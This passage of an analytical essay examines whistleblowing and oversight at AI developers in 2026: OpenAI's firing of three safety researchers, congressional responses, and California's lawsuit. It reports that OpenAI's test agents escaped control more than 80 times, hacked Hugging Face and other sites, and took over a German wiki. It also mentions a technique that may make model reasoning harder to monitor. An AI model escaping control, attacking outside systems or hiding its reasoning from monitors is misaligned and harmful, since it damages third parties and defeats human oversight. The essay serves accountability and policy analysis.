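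Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and warned against stifling American innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Trump published his voluntary accord with AI companies three weeks after Coxon's post, but the summer's hacking incidents could have led to the accord without Coxon.

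Hawley and Blumenthal's letter to congressional leaders hints at what persuades legislators. The passage Solender quoted relied on the "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites, which anyone could verify. Predictions are easier to dismiss, and one senior Democrat told Solender that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A member of Congress could act on a report of a skipped test without having an opinion about extinction.

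### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack for six days, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

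OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". It said in a public statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled.

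The researchers replied in a letter to three of OpenAI's internal oversight bodies, which they published on October 8. The letter, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and their posts on X give a different account:

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation |
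| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, consulted his managers, and coordinated with directors and top executives |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

They also denied being the source of a September news report, which suggested that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model might make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. Korbak and Balesni worked on preserving people's ability to monitor that reasoning, and the letter argued that the leak had damaged their efforts to agree on limits with other companies.

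Outsiders cannot check either account. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly inspected the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, though they can look like concealment, and once the messages are gone neither side can easily prove what they contained. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a real security interest in controlling it.

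Korbak and colleagues say they acted within the company's "norms" at the time, which is a weaker claim than having followed every written rule. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both sides could be sincere if staff were used to talking freely with outside researchers and the company then began to enforce rules that few people had applied strictly.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote a memo about protecting the company's models from espionage and, after a major security incident, shared it with the board. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner said human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him, by his account for leaking a safety document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

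By their own account, the three researchers dismissed in 2026 were doing the work OpenAI had assigned them, not whistleblowing. They deny giving outsiders confidential information. In their letter, they warn that AI models are becoming harder to monitor, but they don't accuse OpenAI of breaking a law or a safety commitment. Some of their supporters in Congress call them "apparent whistleblowers", which is hard to reconcile with their defence because it implies they revealed something OpenAI wanted to hide.

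Even if they did, the law probably wouldn't protect them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

That is reasonable for an evaluator with no connection to the company, but harder to defend for one the company has invited in to investigate an accident. The programmer in the skipped-test example might have no more protection for truthfully answering an invited evaluator's question than for phoning a newspaper. A narrow rule could protect staff who answer questions within the scope of an investigation their employer commissioned. This would not put trade secrets at greater risk if the evaluator was already bound to confidentiality.

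The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader replied that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

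Korbak and colleagues worried most about the people who remained, writing that the abrupt dismissals and the rumours about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. No measurement confirms this, and people who have just lost their jobs may overestimate the effect on others. But a small change in each person's willingness to report could matter a great deal. If fear cut each person's chance of reporting the skipped test from 5% to 2%, the chance that at least one of the ten who knew would report it would fall from 40% to 18%, slightly too low to deter the research manager. Not knowing which conversations might get them fired is enough to make staff afraid, even if they don't believe that OpenAI punished the three for their views.

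On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had disclosed and to whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They set a deadline of November 13, but as members of the minority party they could not compel an answer. OpenAI does not appear to have published one, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued.

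### Whether any report led to enforcement

| Episode | Whistleblowing? | What changed | Consequences for leaders | Finding of a safety breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements | Yes, in the complaint to the SEC and the disclosure about India | OpenAI dropped the clause and later published a reporting policy; a federal bill followed | None known; Altman apologised | None |
| Dismissed executive | Debatable | Nothing that can be traced to her | None known | None |
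| Coxon's resignation | No, on a strict definition | New support for existing bills | None known | None |
| Three researchers | Not on their own account | Questions from 20 members of Congress | None known | None |

No insider's report appears to have led an authority to find that an AI developer breached a safety duty. The closest to a test case is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The letter from the three dismissed employees can't have prompted the investigation, because Bonta's office had announced it in September and served a subpoena the day before news of the dismissals broke.

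The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has said that it is tightening internet access and adding monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect its customers' data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

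The lawsuit rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Its first page doesn't list SB 53, but the unfair competition law also covers conduct that other laws forbid, so the state might still argue that OpenAI broke its safety framework. The state has named OpenAI's foundation and its company as defendants and left room for up to 100 others. It has not yet named any executives. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for the hacks, but no official has publicly singled out a manager.

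The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, far less than the $50 million the launch is worth in the skipped-test example. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to obey a court order on its future conduct, which could cost the company more than the penalties.

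Insiders played a limited part in exposing the incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site, which the company had reportedly known for months. OpenAI itself acknowledged to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27.

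That leaves at least 53 incidents that the public didn't know about. Some people inside OpenAI must have known about them, but no employee is known to have reported any of them to an authority. Whistleblowing data rarely include incidents like these. Many of the 53 may have been minor, and a confidential report could have reached the attorney general without becoming public.

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to Constantin's summary of Casar's letter, which relies on New York Times reporting. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August.

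If the reports are accurate, this was internal whistleblowing about a serious danger, and it is closer to the skipped-test example than any of the four famous episodes. The warning also appears to have been right, because when OpenAI later ran its new monitoring system on records of the attack, the system flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees had reached people who could act, but those people preferred to keep the schedule. A report to the directors or the attorney general might have achieved more, but nothing public suggests that either employee made one.

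The state's attorney general argues that the danger is urgent by quoting a general warning from current and former OpenAI employees, who described a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Their statement exposed no breach, but it may make it harder for OpenAI to claim that nobody could have foreseen what its agents did. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Nolan notes, but has not announced any result.

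No employee report made under SB 53 or through the European AI Office's online tool appears to have become public. Both channels are confidential, so reports could exist without outsiders knowing. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports received from risk staff. One company has had more than 80 losses of control, so a very low number of reports would more likely reflect distrust of the channel than a lack of anything to report.
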